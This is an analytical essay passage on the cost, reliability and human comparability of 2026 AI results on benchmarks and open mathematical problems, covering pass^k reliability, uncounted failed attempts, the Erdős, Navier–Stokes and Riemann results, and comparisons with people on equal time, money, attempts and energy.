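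These figures are all prices for benchmark scores. Completing a real job may also require retries, checks and a person to approve the result, and those costs may not fall as quickly. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, some of its own work tasks, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model gets every attempt right, whereas Cline kept the best of several attempts. The exam's 544 questions are meant to be easy for people. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, an original and three close variants.

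Each model answered every question six times without tools. Kelly and colleagues then calculated pass^4, the probability that four attempts drawn from the six are all correct. A model that answers a question correctly five times out of six has an 83% chance of being right in one attempt and is certain to be right at least once in four, but its pass^4 is only 33%. The strictest measure requires four correct attempts on all four questions in a family, or 16 correct answers.

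| Model | One attempt | At least one of four | All four | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time with one attempt, but averaged 85.8% when all 16 answers had to be correct. Requiring every answer to be correct turns small differences in single-attempt accuracy into large ones. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one attempt and 29.4 points behind on the strictest measure.

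However, the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, made most of its errors on about a dozen questions that it almost always got wrong. It therefore got 16 answers in a row right 92.4% of the time, compared with about 70% if its errors had been random. Four attempts solved practically no more questions than one, whereas repeated sampling would help Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, whose answers vary a lot. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model failed every time and half from questions it sometimes got right.

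Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks, since they solve at least one question in almost every family. That seems too generous, because a model that correctly counts the objects in three pictures but fails on the fourth in all six attempts may well lack something the fourth requires.

The scores also don't show how reliable the models are in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had made at least one of their test models fail, although 16 of the 18 models in the results came out after question collection ended. Individual human raters, working with pen and paper, got 90.8% of the original questions right. Nobody asked them to answer repeatedly or to do the variants, so there is no human figure to compare with the 85.8%.

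Longer reasoning made the models more reliable on some tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon got all 16 answers right in 55% of the mathematical and algorithmic families at low effort and in 97.5% at high effort. On vision tasks, the same change raised its score only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Gemini 4 Neon gained nothing overall from using about 9,900 reasoning tokens per question instead of 800. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers, and longer reasoning does not necessarily correct a misread picture.

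## Open mathematical problems, from one agent to ten thousand, 2026

Benchmark problems have known answers, so testers can tell when a model has solved one and work out what the solution cost. Nobody can say beforehand how much computation an open problem will take, or whether any amount will be enough. In 2026, AI systems settled hundreds of open problems on budgets from about a hundred dollars to several million.

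| Month | Result | Budget | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | nine Erdős statements, Google DeepMind | a few hundred dollars each | solved problems only |
| August | ten proofs, OpenAI | under $2,000 each | solved problems only |
| August | partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, Anthropic | 31 million output tokens | this result |
| September | two Erdős conjectures, GPT-6 Astra in Epoch AI's test | at most $300 per attempt | every attempt |
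| September | Navier–Stokes problem, OpenAI | about 130 billion output tokens | this problem |
| October | over 700 results, OpenAI | about three hours of ChatGPT Pro each | average result |
| November | Riemann hypothesis, Anthropic | not disclosed | |

Most of these figures leave out the failures. If a system solves a share s of the problems it tries, it fails (1 − s)/s times for every success, so

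cost per result = cost of a success + (1 − s)/s × cost of a failure

A system that solves half of its problems fails once for every success, and one that solves 2% fails 49 times. A failed run also tends to use more compute, because it continues until its budget runs out, while a successful run stops when it finds a proof.

### Nine Erdős statements in May

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists more than 1,200 problems posed by Paul Erdős and his collaborators. Some are famous, and others had attracted almost no attention before the site existed. Volunteers have translated many of them into Lean, which makes them convenient for automated search because Lean can reject failed proofs without anyone having to read them.

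In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus on all 353 Lean statements available at the time. It settled nine (2.5%). Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) count more strictly in *FrontierMath Erdős*, where they judge that the system unambiguously resolved four of the seven problems to which the nine statements belong.

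The simplest version of the system generates and checks proofs in a loop, starting from a Lean file that contains the theorem and a placeholder for the proof. Gemini 3.1 Pro edits the file, Lean tries to compile it, and any error messages go into the model's next turn. If gaps remain at the end of a round, the model adds a note on what it has learned, and the next round starts from that file. Several agents can run this loop at once, without access to each other's work.

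In the full version, which produced the nine results, agents can also send gaps in their proofs to AlphaProof, the olympiad prover, and they share a pool of unfinished proofs. Lean can only confirm that a proof is complete, not show which of two unfinished proofs is closer, so a cheaper Gemini model compares them and gives them Elo ratings. The agents choose which proof to continue partly by rating.

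Tsoukalas and colleagues later gave the simple version 100 attempts at each of the nine statements, and it solved them all. The full version was two to five times cheaper on two of the hardest problems, #125 and #138, but about half as cost-efficient on most of the others. The shared pool probably explains much of this. A proof may need several difficult lemmas, and if two agents each find a different one, neither can finish unless they share their files. On an easier problem, one agent soon finishes alone, so running ten coordinated agents with a rating system adds unnecessary expense.

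The comparison covers only problems that the full version had already solved, so it can't show whether the simple version could solve others. It does show that the loop needs a strong model. With two smaller Gemini models in place of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the simple version solved none of the nine problems. AlphaProof searching alone also solved none. When the full version failed, it often left the whole difficulty in one unproved lemma that restated the theorem, or relied on published results that did not exist.

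The price of a few hundred dollars per problem covers only successes, and Tsoukalas and colleagues state that it excludes the cost of searching all 353 statements. At an assumed $300 per statement, solved or not, the run would have cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per problem solved. The actual cost may be higher, since failed runs continued for up to 3,000 rounds.

Costs based on successful runs can mislead even for a single problem. *h1* (2026) describes an October retest of six of these problems with a different agent and the same Gemini model. All 16 attempts at #125 ended in Lean timeouts, so that problem has no cost per success, and an average of such costs would omit it.

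Success rates depend on the list of problems as well as the system. AlphaProof Nexus proved 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences, or 9%, more than three times its rate on the Erdős statements. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns about another figure that people cite, 13 successes on 700 Erdős conjectures, because the AI had found some of the 13 solutions in the literature and nobody had checked independently that all 700 were open.

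### August's proofs and the missing denominator

On 1 August, OpenAI published ten proofs by an internal version of its next major model, Astra. There had been no progress on the main result for each problem in at least a decade. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by Mowshowitz, quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt calling the results "a big deal". OpenAI put the cost at less than $2,000 per problem, at the token prices of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra went on sale at about twice those prices, so the same tokens would cost up to about $4,000.

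Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. That number could affect the cost per result far more than the choice of price list. Assuming failures cost as much as successes, each result cost up to $4,000 at the older prices if the model solved half the problems, and up to $100,000 if it solved one in fifty.

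Nine days later, Anthropic announced progress towards the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis states that all the "nontrivial" zeros of the zeta function, which is closely related to the distribution of prime numbers, lie on one line. An unreleased version of Claude raised the proven minimum share of zeros on that line from 41.6% to 67.2%. According to *Anthropic Searched the Riemann Hypothesis Using 31M Output Tokens* (2026), Anthropic said that the method could not reach 100%.

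The 31 million tokens are about half of what o3-preview used on each ARC puzzle in its 1,024-sample run, less than two years earlier. The amount of computation can hardly explain why the smaller budget produced a theorem when the larger one produced a grid of coloured cells. The later model was much better, whatever search took place.

### The Navier–Stokes swarm

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. A Millennium Prize Problem, worth a million dollars, asks whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it need not. In the proof, a smooth outside force sets a resting fluid moving so that its speed grows without limit in a finite time, while its energy stays finite.

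OpenAI started on 1 September with all the open Millennium Prize problems and several others, using an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra. The work went roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI divided the agents into groups. Members of a group could message each other, run code and read a stored copy of the internet.
2. Different groups received different versions of each problem. On Navier–Stokes, some tried to prove that flows stay smooth, and others looked for a breakdown.
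3. Nearly 100 agents solved an easier problem in about 50 hours. They showed that the Euler equations, which are the same equations without viscosity, can break down even with no outside force.
4. OpenAI took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. It moved agents there from the other Millennium problems and put the Euler solution in their prompts.
5. After a while, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to gather the most useful ideas from every group and pass them on.

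The group that found the proof had received ideas in this way and had about 10,000 agents working at once. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

According to the published totals, agents wrote about 300 billion output tokens across all the problems OpenAI tried, including about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. The remaining 170 billion or so went to the other problems, but OpenAI does not say whether it counted the Euler work with those or with Navier–Stokes. The 88 hours run from the launch of the whole effort, so they include the time before OpenAI concentrated on Navier–Stokes.

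OpenAI executives said solving the problem cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison (2026) calculated in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that all 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, estimates the cost from the computation instead of retail prices and arrives at $2.7 million.

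If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, each would have written about 13 million tokens and sent 270 messages. That is one message per 48,000 tokens, nearly the length of one o3-preview sample on an ARC puzzle. The agents therefore worked alone for long stretches between messages. People made some of the important decisions. They chose the variants, judged that the Euler result made Navier–Stokes promising, moved the agents, and partway through replaced the model with a further trained version.

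OpenAI began after hearing rumours that others had solved two Millennium problems. The rumours were about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic. They had spent about a year working on the subject with the help of Claude and Codex. On 15 August they proved that the Euler equations can break down under an outside force, which Scientific American calls a key step towards Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster complained that OpenAI had started only after hearing of their work, and asked whether it had trained its model on their Codex sessions. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work, but said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. It acknowledged that the pair had solved the forced Euler problem first.

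Token counts also leave out the influence of a rumour like this, which suggests that a famous problem is within reach and therefore worth risking a large budget on. Willison wonders whether just knowing that an unpublished solution exists could now prompt millions of dollars of spending.

### Seven hundred results in October

On 6 October, OpenAI published 706 results at once, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). They came from the same line of internal models as the Navier–Stokes proof, but with far smaller compute budgets. The average result used about as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. This time OpenAI also released statistics on how many problems it had tried.

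The three-hour figure covers only successful attempts. If one problem in ten yielded a result and failures took as long as successes, each result took about 30 hours of Pro thinking. At the 2.5% success rate of AlphaProof Nexus on Erdős statements, each would have taken nearly 120 hours, which is still small compared with the compute budget for Navier–Stokes.

An hour of Pro thinking may include some parallel sampling. According to OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5, that model's Pro setting used parallel test-time compute, which means it ran several lines of reasoning at once. If the 2026 version works the same way, three hours of it could correspond to many more hours of a single line of reasoning. Running the model again can still solve more problems. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 very hard problems in each of two runs. Four problems were solved in both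 runs, so the two runs together solved eight.

Binder tried to compare the computation behind OpenAI's and other developers' results on a common scale, but warns that the estimates are highly uncertain. For nine solutions with usable data, the computation cost about $110 on average, and the most expensive cost 50 times as much as the cheapest. Writing a proof in Lean cost more than finding it, averaging $940 across 49 formalizations. By these estimates, solving Navier–Stokes took about 24,000 times as much computation as the average of the nine.

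Binder's survey also weakens one argument for the amplification view, Blumberg's suggestion that AI succeeds where people find it tedious to search for a short counterexample. Binder ranked open problems by how often mathematicians mention them in titles and abstracts, and looked at those in the top 300 that AI had helped to settle since May. Explicit counterexamples made up a fifth of these results, compared with a quarter of the results by people over the previous decade.

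### A budget fixed in advance

In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao said that developers announce their successes on such problems but not their failures, and often leave out the number of attempts and the cost. He added that outsiders usually can't tell how much mathematicians helped or how much of a solution was already in print. Adamczewski and Bloom describe such reporting as "a numerator without a denominator", and add that different models rarely try the same problems.

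Their benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, is an attempt to count the problems AI fails to solve as well as those it solves. Bloom selected 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and seemed especially hard and interesting. Any solution by a person would have merited a paper in a high-level journal. A model gets one attempt at each conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours, and must prove or disprove it in Lean. It has no network access or human help, but it can run code, consult 476,000 stored mathematics papers and delegate work to subagents.

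A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. The other four models, two older ones from OpenAI and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable, solved none. The run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution with failures included. The two solutions cost $218 and $247, so GPT-6 Astra would have solved neither under a $200 limit.

Epoch AI then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, with larger budgets and some changes to the agent. These were less systematic, but they show how often the model repeats a success:

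| Conjecture | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| #74, on graphs that are nearly bipartite | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| #126, on prime factors of sums | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| #1, on sets with distinct subset sums | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| #548, on trees inside graphs | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571, on graphs that avoid a given graph | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

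Problem #1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and is probably the oldest on the list. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The powers of two, from 1 to 2^(n−1), form such a set. Erdős asked whether the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. GPT-6 Astra showed that it can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2^n.

The extra attempts raised the total cost elevenfold, to over $220,000, and the number of solved conjectures from two to five. Epoch AI completed 172 attempts across 56 of the other conjectures, and none succeeded. The average success rate per attempt could still be as high as about 1.7%, so a much larger budget might solve some of them. But the model's chance of success clearly ranges from near certainty on #74 to little or none on most of the list.

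By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, counting solutions from any source, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's October release. Bloom had fixed the list beforehand, so it can be used to check that release without relying on OpenAI's choice of problems. The other 51 problems were still open after two months of attempts by anyone, at any budget.

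That is still fast progress, since Bloom estimates that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. The rules may also lead us to underestimate what models can do, because a model can find a correct argument and then run out of money while formalizing it. Binder's figures suggest that formalization is often the more expensive part.

The budget is modest by 2026 standards. Another Epoch AI benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, allows four runs per problem, each with a million output tokens, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026). OpenAI used more than 30,000 times as many tokens on Navier–Stokes.

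### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, independent mathematicians confirmed that it was correct, using several proof checkers. Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's compute the work used. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) argues that it must have been far more than an individual could afford, but gives no figure.

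The length of the proof allows a rough guess at the cost of writing out the final text once. At ten tokens per line, that would take 170 million tokens, more than five times the total for Anthropic's August result. At GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million, it would cost only about $8,500. Claude's price may differ, and scripts may have generated some of the lines. The real total also includes the search for the argument and every draft that failed to compile, which nobody outside Anthropic can estimate from the length of the finished proof.

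In a letter quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes choosing the direction, after which Claude led for a long stretch. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and found the right place to apply them. From there, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge singles out one of Claude's suggestions as startling. An earlier argument for a simpler version of the hypothesis relies on a kind of repetition that whole numbers lack, and Claude proposed imitating it with a chain of transformations whose length grows with the size of the problem.

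The timeline in the letter starts with an OpenAI result announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November, 41 days later. Another company therefore paid for part of the groundwork, and a full account of the resources used would have to include its spending and Alpöge's own time.

### One agent or ten thousand

Repeated success by single agents is the best evidence in these results for the quality view. GPT-6 Astra disproved #74 in all six of its attempts, and Bloom found three distinct arguments among them on a first reading. Six successes in a row would be very unlikely if most attempts were poor and only a lucky few worked. Each attempt lasted 5 to 19 hours, and the agent could test ideas in Lean and delegate to subagents, so it may have done a good deal of searching within each attempt. But no outside procedure had to pick one winner from a thousand candidates.

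Trying many problems once each is also a form of parallel sampling, with Lean as the selector. A mathematician may work on a handful of questions in a decade, while an AI company can run a model on hundreds and publish whatever it solves. A model that fails on most of a list can therefore still produce many results. The repeat runs suggest that this approach mostly finds problems that suit the model, which it can solve repeatedly, and only sometimes finds flukes.

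The swarm's result is harder to interpret because OpenAI has not reported a run with fewer agents, or one without messages, so it is impossible to tell how much coordination added. If a single agent with 13 million tokens had one chance in 10,000 of solving Navier–Stokes, then 10,000 agents working independently would have had a 63% chance that at least one of them solved it. The account of the work suggests that coordination helped, because the winning group started from the Euler solution and other groups' ideas, which independent agents could not have used.

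Controlled comparisons exist only on a much smaller scale. The full version of AlphaProof Nexus, with its shared pool and AlphaProof, cut costs by a factor of two to five on two hard problems and raised them on most of the rest. Adamczewski and Bloom report that, on conjectures about integer sequences, an agent that could delegate to subagents did no better than a basic one. Coordination may matter more on a problem as long and difficult as Navier–Stokes, but neither experiment suggests that it could make up for a weak model.

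OpenAI launched the swarm because its new model had done much better than earlier ones on its tests. Nearly 100 agents running that model produced a result on the Euler equations, which the larger group then built on. If they wrote at the same speed as the Navier–Stokes agents, they used about 740 million tokens, which would cost roughly $37,000 at GPT-6 Astra's prices.

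## Comparisons with humans on equal time, money, attempts and energy

The roughly $37,000 of tokens behind OpenAI's Euler result would pay a mathematician for about nine weeks at $100 an hour. That is cheap for a problem on which specialists have spent much of their careers. But generating the tokens probably took more energy than a human brain uses in ten working years, and nearly 100 agents wrote them in about 50 hours, a pace no research group could match. Whether an AI result counts as better than human work therefore depends on which resource is held equal.

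### Tao's altered olympiad

On 19 July 2025, the day OpenAI announced its gold-level result and two days before Google announced its own, Tao described in a post how much the difficulty of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) would change if the organisers altered its format. Each country sends six students, who normally work alone with pen and paper. The left column of the table lists Tao's changes, and the right column gives similar practices from AI results before and after his post.

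| Change to the students' contest | Similar practice with AI |
|---|---|
| Several days for each problem | AlphaProof's two to three days per problem in 2024 |
| The team leader rewrites the problems in an easier format | Experts' translation of the 2024 problems into Lean |
| Calculators, proof assistants, textbooks or the internet | Lean, code execution and stored papers |
| All six students work on one problem and share their progress | The groups of agents on Navier–Stokes |
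| The leader suggests approaches and steps in when a student is stuck | Google's general hints in 2025 |
| The leader submits only the best of the six solutions | MathArena's tournament among 32 proofs |
| A team without a good solution withdraws, and nobody hears of it | Problems that companies tried and did not report |

Tao wrote that students who might not always win bronze under the normal rules might reliably reach gold under some of these altered rules. Tao also imagined a machine that gives the students months to work while only four and a half hours pass in the exam hall. An AI company with enough chips can do something close to this.

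An average school student would score close to zero even with all seven advantages, because extra time and teamwork mainly help people who already come near a solution. Several of these advantages are also normal in research, where mathematicians work on a problem for months, exchange partial results and publish only what succeeds, so exam rules are a sensible standard for olympiad scores but not for the Erdős problems or Navier–Stokes.

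### Equal time

In November 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, made one of the first careful comparisons of AI agents and human experts given equal time. Its benchmark, RE-Bench, has seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning engineering, and 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at them. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and a score of 1 matches a strong solution written by the designers. The agents ran on models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview.

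METR compared people and agents using best-of-k scores. A total budget of T hours can cover k separate attempts of T/k hours each, and only the best score counts. An agent with eight hours could make sixteen half-hour attempts. For people, a 32-hour budget meant the best of four eight-hour attempts.

| Total time per task | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
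| 8 hours | The experts were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the best agent |

The agents wrote and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, who probably needed much of the first two hours just to understand the code. After that, the experts gained more than the agents from each extra hour because they built on their earlier work, whereas a longer budget mostly gave the agents more attempts from scratch. So in 2024, the agents' lead on short budgets came from speed and repetition, as the amplification view would predict.

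Two years later, the experts' advantage on long tasks has largely disappeared, at least where a program can check the result. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization tasks. It also updates METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that a model completes half the time. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it was up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks and was doubling about every 3.6 months.

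A longer time horizon is better evidence for the quality view than most contest scores. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task as a coherent piece of work that can't be trivially split up, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR also runs each agent six times per task and uses its success rate, so one lucky run in six does not count as a success. A developer therefore can't lengthen the horizon just by adding parallel attempts and keeping the best, though the agent may still do a lot of trial and error within a run.

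The human times in this measure are less reliable. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, but they start each task without background knowledge of the project, and someone familiar with the code would finish sooner. For many tasks, nobody has measured a human time. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

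METR also averages only the times of people who succeeded. This makes people look faster, just as AI cost figures that leave out failed runs make AI look cheaper. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that taking failed human attempts into account lengthens the models' horizons by 28% to 47% but hardly changes the doubling time.

The difficulty of tasks for AI does not rise steadily with the time they take people. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking them thirty minutes. Increasing the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

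Models do worse against people when success depends on judgement. In the same round of tests, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at tasks that need judgement too. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it.

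Equal time on a benchmark task may favour AI more than equal time at work would. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons projected from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google found in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that difference is to be expected, because company staff know their projects well and their tasks are messier than METR's.

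These horizons don't measure how long the model takes. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete, partly because they often write working code in one go. A comparison on equal time would therefore favour AI more, even without parallel attempts.

Another approach gives equal working time to people who all have AI help. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours of active work to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight. This was a pilot on a single task, and it compared two models rather than AI with unaided people. But it measures how much human time a better model saves, which matters to employers.

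### Equal money

ARC Prize paid people roughly $5 per puzzle on ARC-AGI-1. At ARC Prize's latest prices, o3-preview cost about five times as much per puzzle with six samples, and about 900 times as much with 1,024. Five dollars would have bought a single sample of 56,000 tokens, but ARC Prize published no score for one sample. There is therefore no comparison at equal cost, which would have been the most relevant one for a buyer in December 2024.

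ARC Prize wrote at the time that o3 was not yet economical, but that readers should plan for such systems to compete with human work fairly soon. Nineteen months later, in July 2026, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 89% of the puzzles at two cents each, so one human attempt now costs as much as about 250 of the model's.

Olympiad contestants are not paid, so a comparison needs an assumed wage. At $50 an hour, nine hours of a student's time costs $450.

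| Who worked on the six problems | Year | Cost | Points out of 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student at the gold threshold | 2025 | $450 | 35 |
| GPT-5, with 32 proofs per problem | 2025 | $54 | 16 |
| Student at the gold threshold | 2026 | $450 | 29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, best results | 2026 | $0.12 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, best results | 2026 | $3.23 | 42 |

In 2025, $450 would have bought eight GPT-5 runs, or 256 proofs per problem, but probably not a gold-medal score. GPT-5 scored zero on two of the six problems in all four of its runs, and full marks on the other four problems would have given it only 28 points. A year later, the student would have to work for 36 cents an hour to match the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol's listed results took ten runs, the matching wage would be $3.60 an hour, still far below a talented mathematician's pay.

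A model that beats humans on price may still rely on many attempts, because each one can be very cheap. For $450, a user could run GPT-5.6 Sol about 140 times. Sol needed far fewer runs than that, and other groups reproduced its perfect score, which is stronger evidence than price that its single attempts are good.

For research mathematics, $100 an hour is a more realistic rate. Epoch AI's first run on 68 Erdős conjectures cost about $20,000, which would pay for 200 hours of a mathematician's time, or less than three hours per conjecture. GPT-6 Astra solved two. Few mathematicians would expect to solve any in that time, since they would spend most of it reading. Epoch AI's later attempts brought the total to five solutions for $220,000, or 2,200 hours, a little over one working year. For almost any mathematician, publishing five papers in high-level journals in a year would be exceptional.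 The comparison is slightly unfair to the mathematician, who would skip most of the list and work on the few conjectures in a familiar field.

Money is the natural measure for someone deciding whether to hire a person or use an AI, but it reflects market conditions as well as ability. The price of the AI depends on competition between companies and on whether investors will cover losses, and a mathematician's wage depends on what else they could earn.

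### Equal attempts

A contestant at the IMO submits one solution per problem, with nobody to choose the best of several. A system that makes k attempts and selects one is most comparable to a group of k people who may submit the best solution any of them found. The human counterpart of coverage is then the share of problems that at least one person in the group solves.

Together, the 630 contestants at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad solved all six problems, and three members of the Chinese team alone had perfect scores. OpenAI's and Google's systems each solved five. Neither company disclosed how many attempts its system made, so we don't know how many contestants would make a fair comparison group. If each system made one attempt, it should be compared with individual contestants, only 26 of whom scored higher. If it made hundreds, a better comparison is with all the contestants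 together, who solved one more problem.

If China's team of six had submitted its best solution to each problem, it would have scored 42 out of 42. A random group of 32 contestants, the same size as one of MathArena's tournaments, would have about a one in seven chance of including at least one of the three Chinese students who solved the sixth problem. Its chance of including anyone who solved that problem would be higher, because other contestants did too. None of the public models in MathArena's test scored on the sixth problem.

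Samples and people also differ in how much they vary. METR reports that on tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, agents based on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts help only with that last third, so coverage would level off at about two thirds. Cotra reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four reliably. A user who could recognise a success would have got much more from repeated attempts with that model than from a single attempt.

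People with different teachers and methods probably differ more from one another than repeated runs of one model do. If so, adding a person to a group helps more than adding a sample, and k samples are equivalent to fewer than k people of the same average ability.

Defenders of mass sampling can reply that medallists were also selected from a large pool. The United States sends six of its roughly 17 million high-school students to the IMO. Comparing one run of a model with one of those six leaves out the millions who never had a chance of qualifying.

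Olympiad medallists are also selected from many students, but this doesn't justify comparing them with the best of a thousand AI answers. Countries choose their teams from results in earlier contests, before anyone has seen the olympiad problems. The AI equivalent is a developer choosing its best model from all those it has trained. Picking the best answer after the attempts are finished is a further advantage that the student does not have. A fair comparison that accounts for selection on both sides would give the best model and the best student one attempt each.

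With equal attempts, the early results look much weaker. Fewer than 1% of AlphaCode's programs were correct, and o3 solved 46 of 102 contest problems with one attempt but 73 with ranking and ten submissions. The best results of 2026 remain strong. For example, GPT-6 Astra disproved Erdős conjecture #74 in all six of its attempts. Equal attempts therefore favour people in the older contests, while the newer results support the view that AI succeeds through the quality of its attempts rather than their number.

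Humans have already made many attempts at famous open problems. Erdős posed the conjecture about distinct subset sums in 1931, and every attempt by mathematicians to settle it before 2026 failed. GPT-6 Astra disproved it in two of four attempts. Even taken together, Epoch AI's later runs are fewer than the mathematicians who have probably tried the best-known problems on the list. This argument is weaker for the obscure Erdős problems, which hardly anyone had worked on.

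### Equal energy

An adult brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses about 180 watt-hours over the nine hours of an olympiad. Epoch AI estimated in February 2025 that a typical ChatGPT answer of about 500 tokens took 0.3 watt-hours, which is 0.6 watt-hours per thousand tokens.

At this rate, the student's 180 watt-hours would generate 300,000 tokens, or 50,000 for each problem. DeepSeek V4 Flash probably used a similar amount. If its tokens cost 20 cents per million, the 12 cents listed for its olympiad results paid for 600,000 of them, which would take 360 watt-hours, twice what the student's brain used. The real figure may well be lower, because the model uses few parameters for each token. But the listed price leaves out the attempts that Cline discarded, and ten runs would take 3.6 kilowatt-hours.

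The price of the listed run puts an upper limit on its energy use. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 12 cents buys 1.2 kilowatt-hours of electricity, just under seven times what the student's brain used. The run cannot have used more unless DeepSeek sells its tokens for less than the electricity costs. So on olympiad mathematics, a cheap model from 2026 and a gold medallist are within about a factor of ten of each other in energy use.

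People are much further ahead on ARC-AGI-1. Ord's ten-year-old needed about four minutes per puzzle, in which time a brain uses 1.3 watt-hours. The table applies the same energy per token to three AI results. The token count for DeepSeek's model is again based on an assumed price.

| Solver | Tokens per puzzle | Energy per puzzle | Multiple of the child's brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 57 million | 34,000 watt-hours | about 26,000 |
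| o3-preview, 6 samples | 335,000 | 200 watt-hours | about 150 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100,000 | 60 watt-hours | about 45 |

The model that is 250 times cheaper than a human tester may therefore use 45 times as much energy as a child. This is possible because energy is a tiny part of what a person costs. ARC Prize put the cost of the energy its testers used at "mere cents" per puzzle, but even that is too high, since 1.3 watt-hours of electricity costs about a hundredth of a cent.

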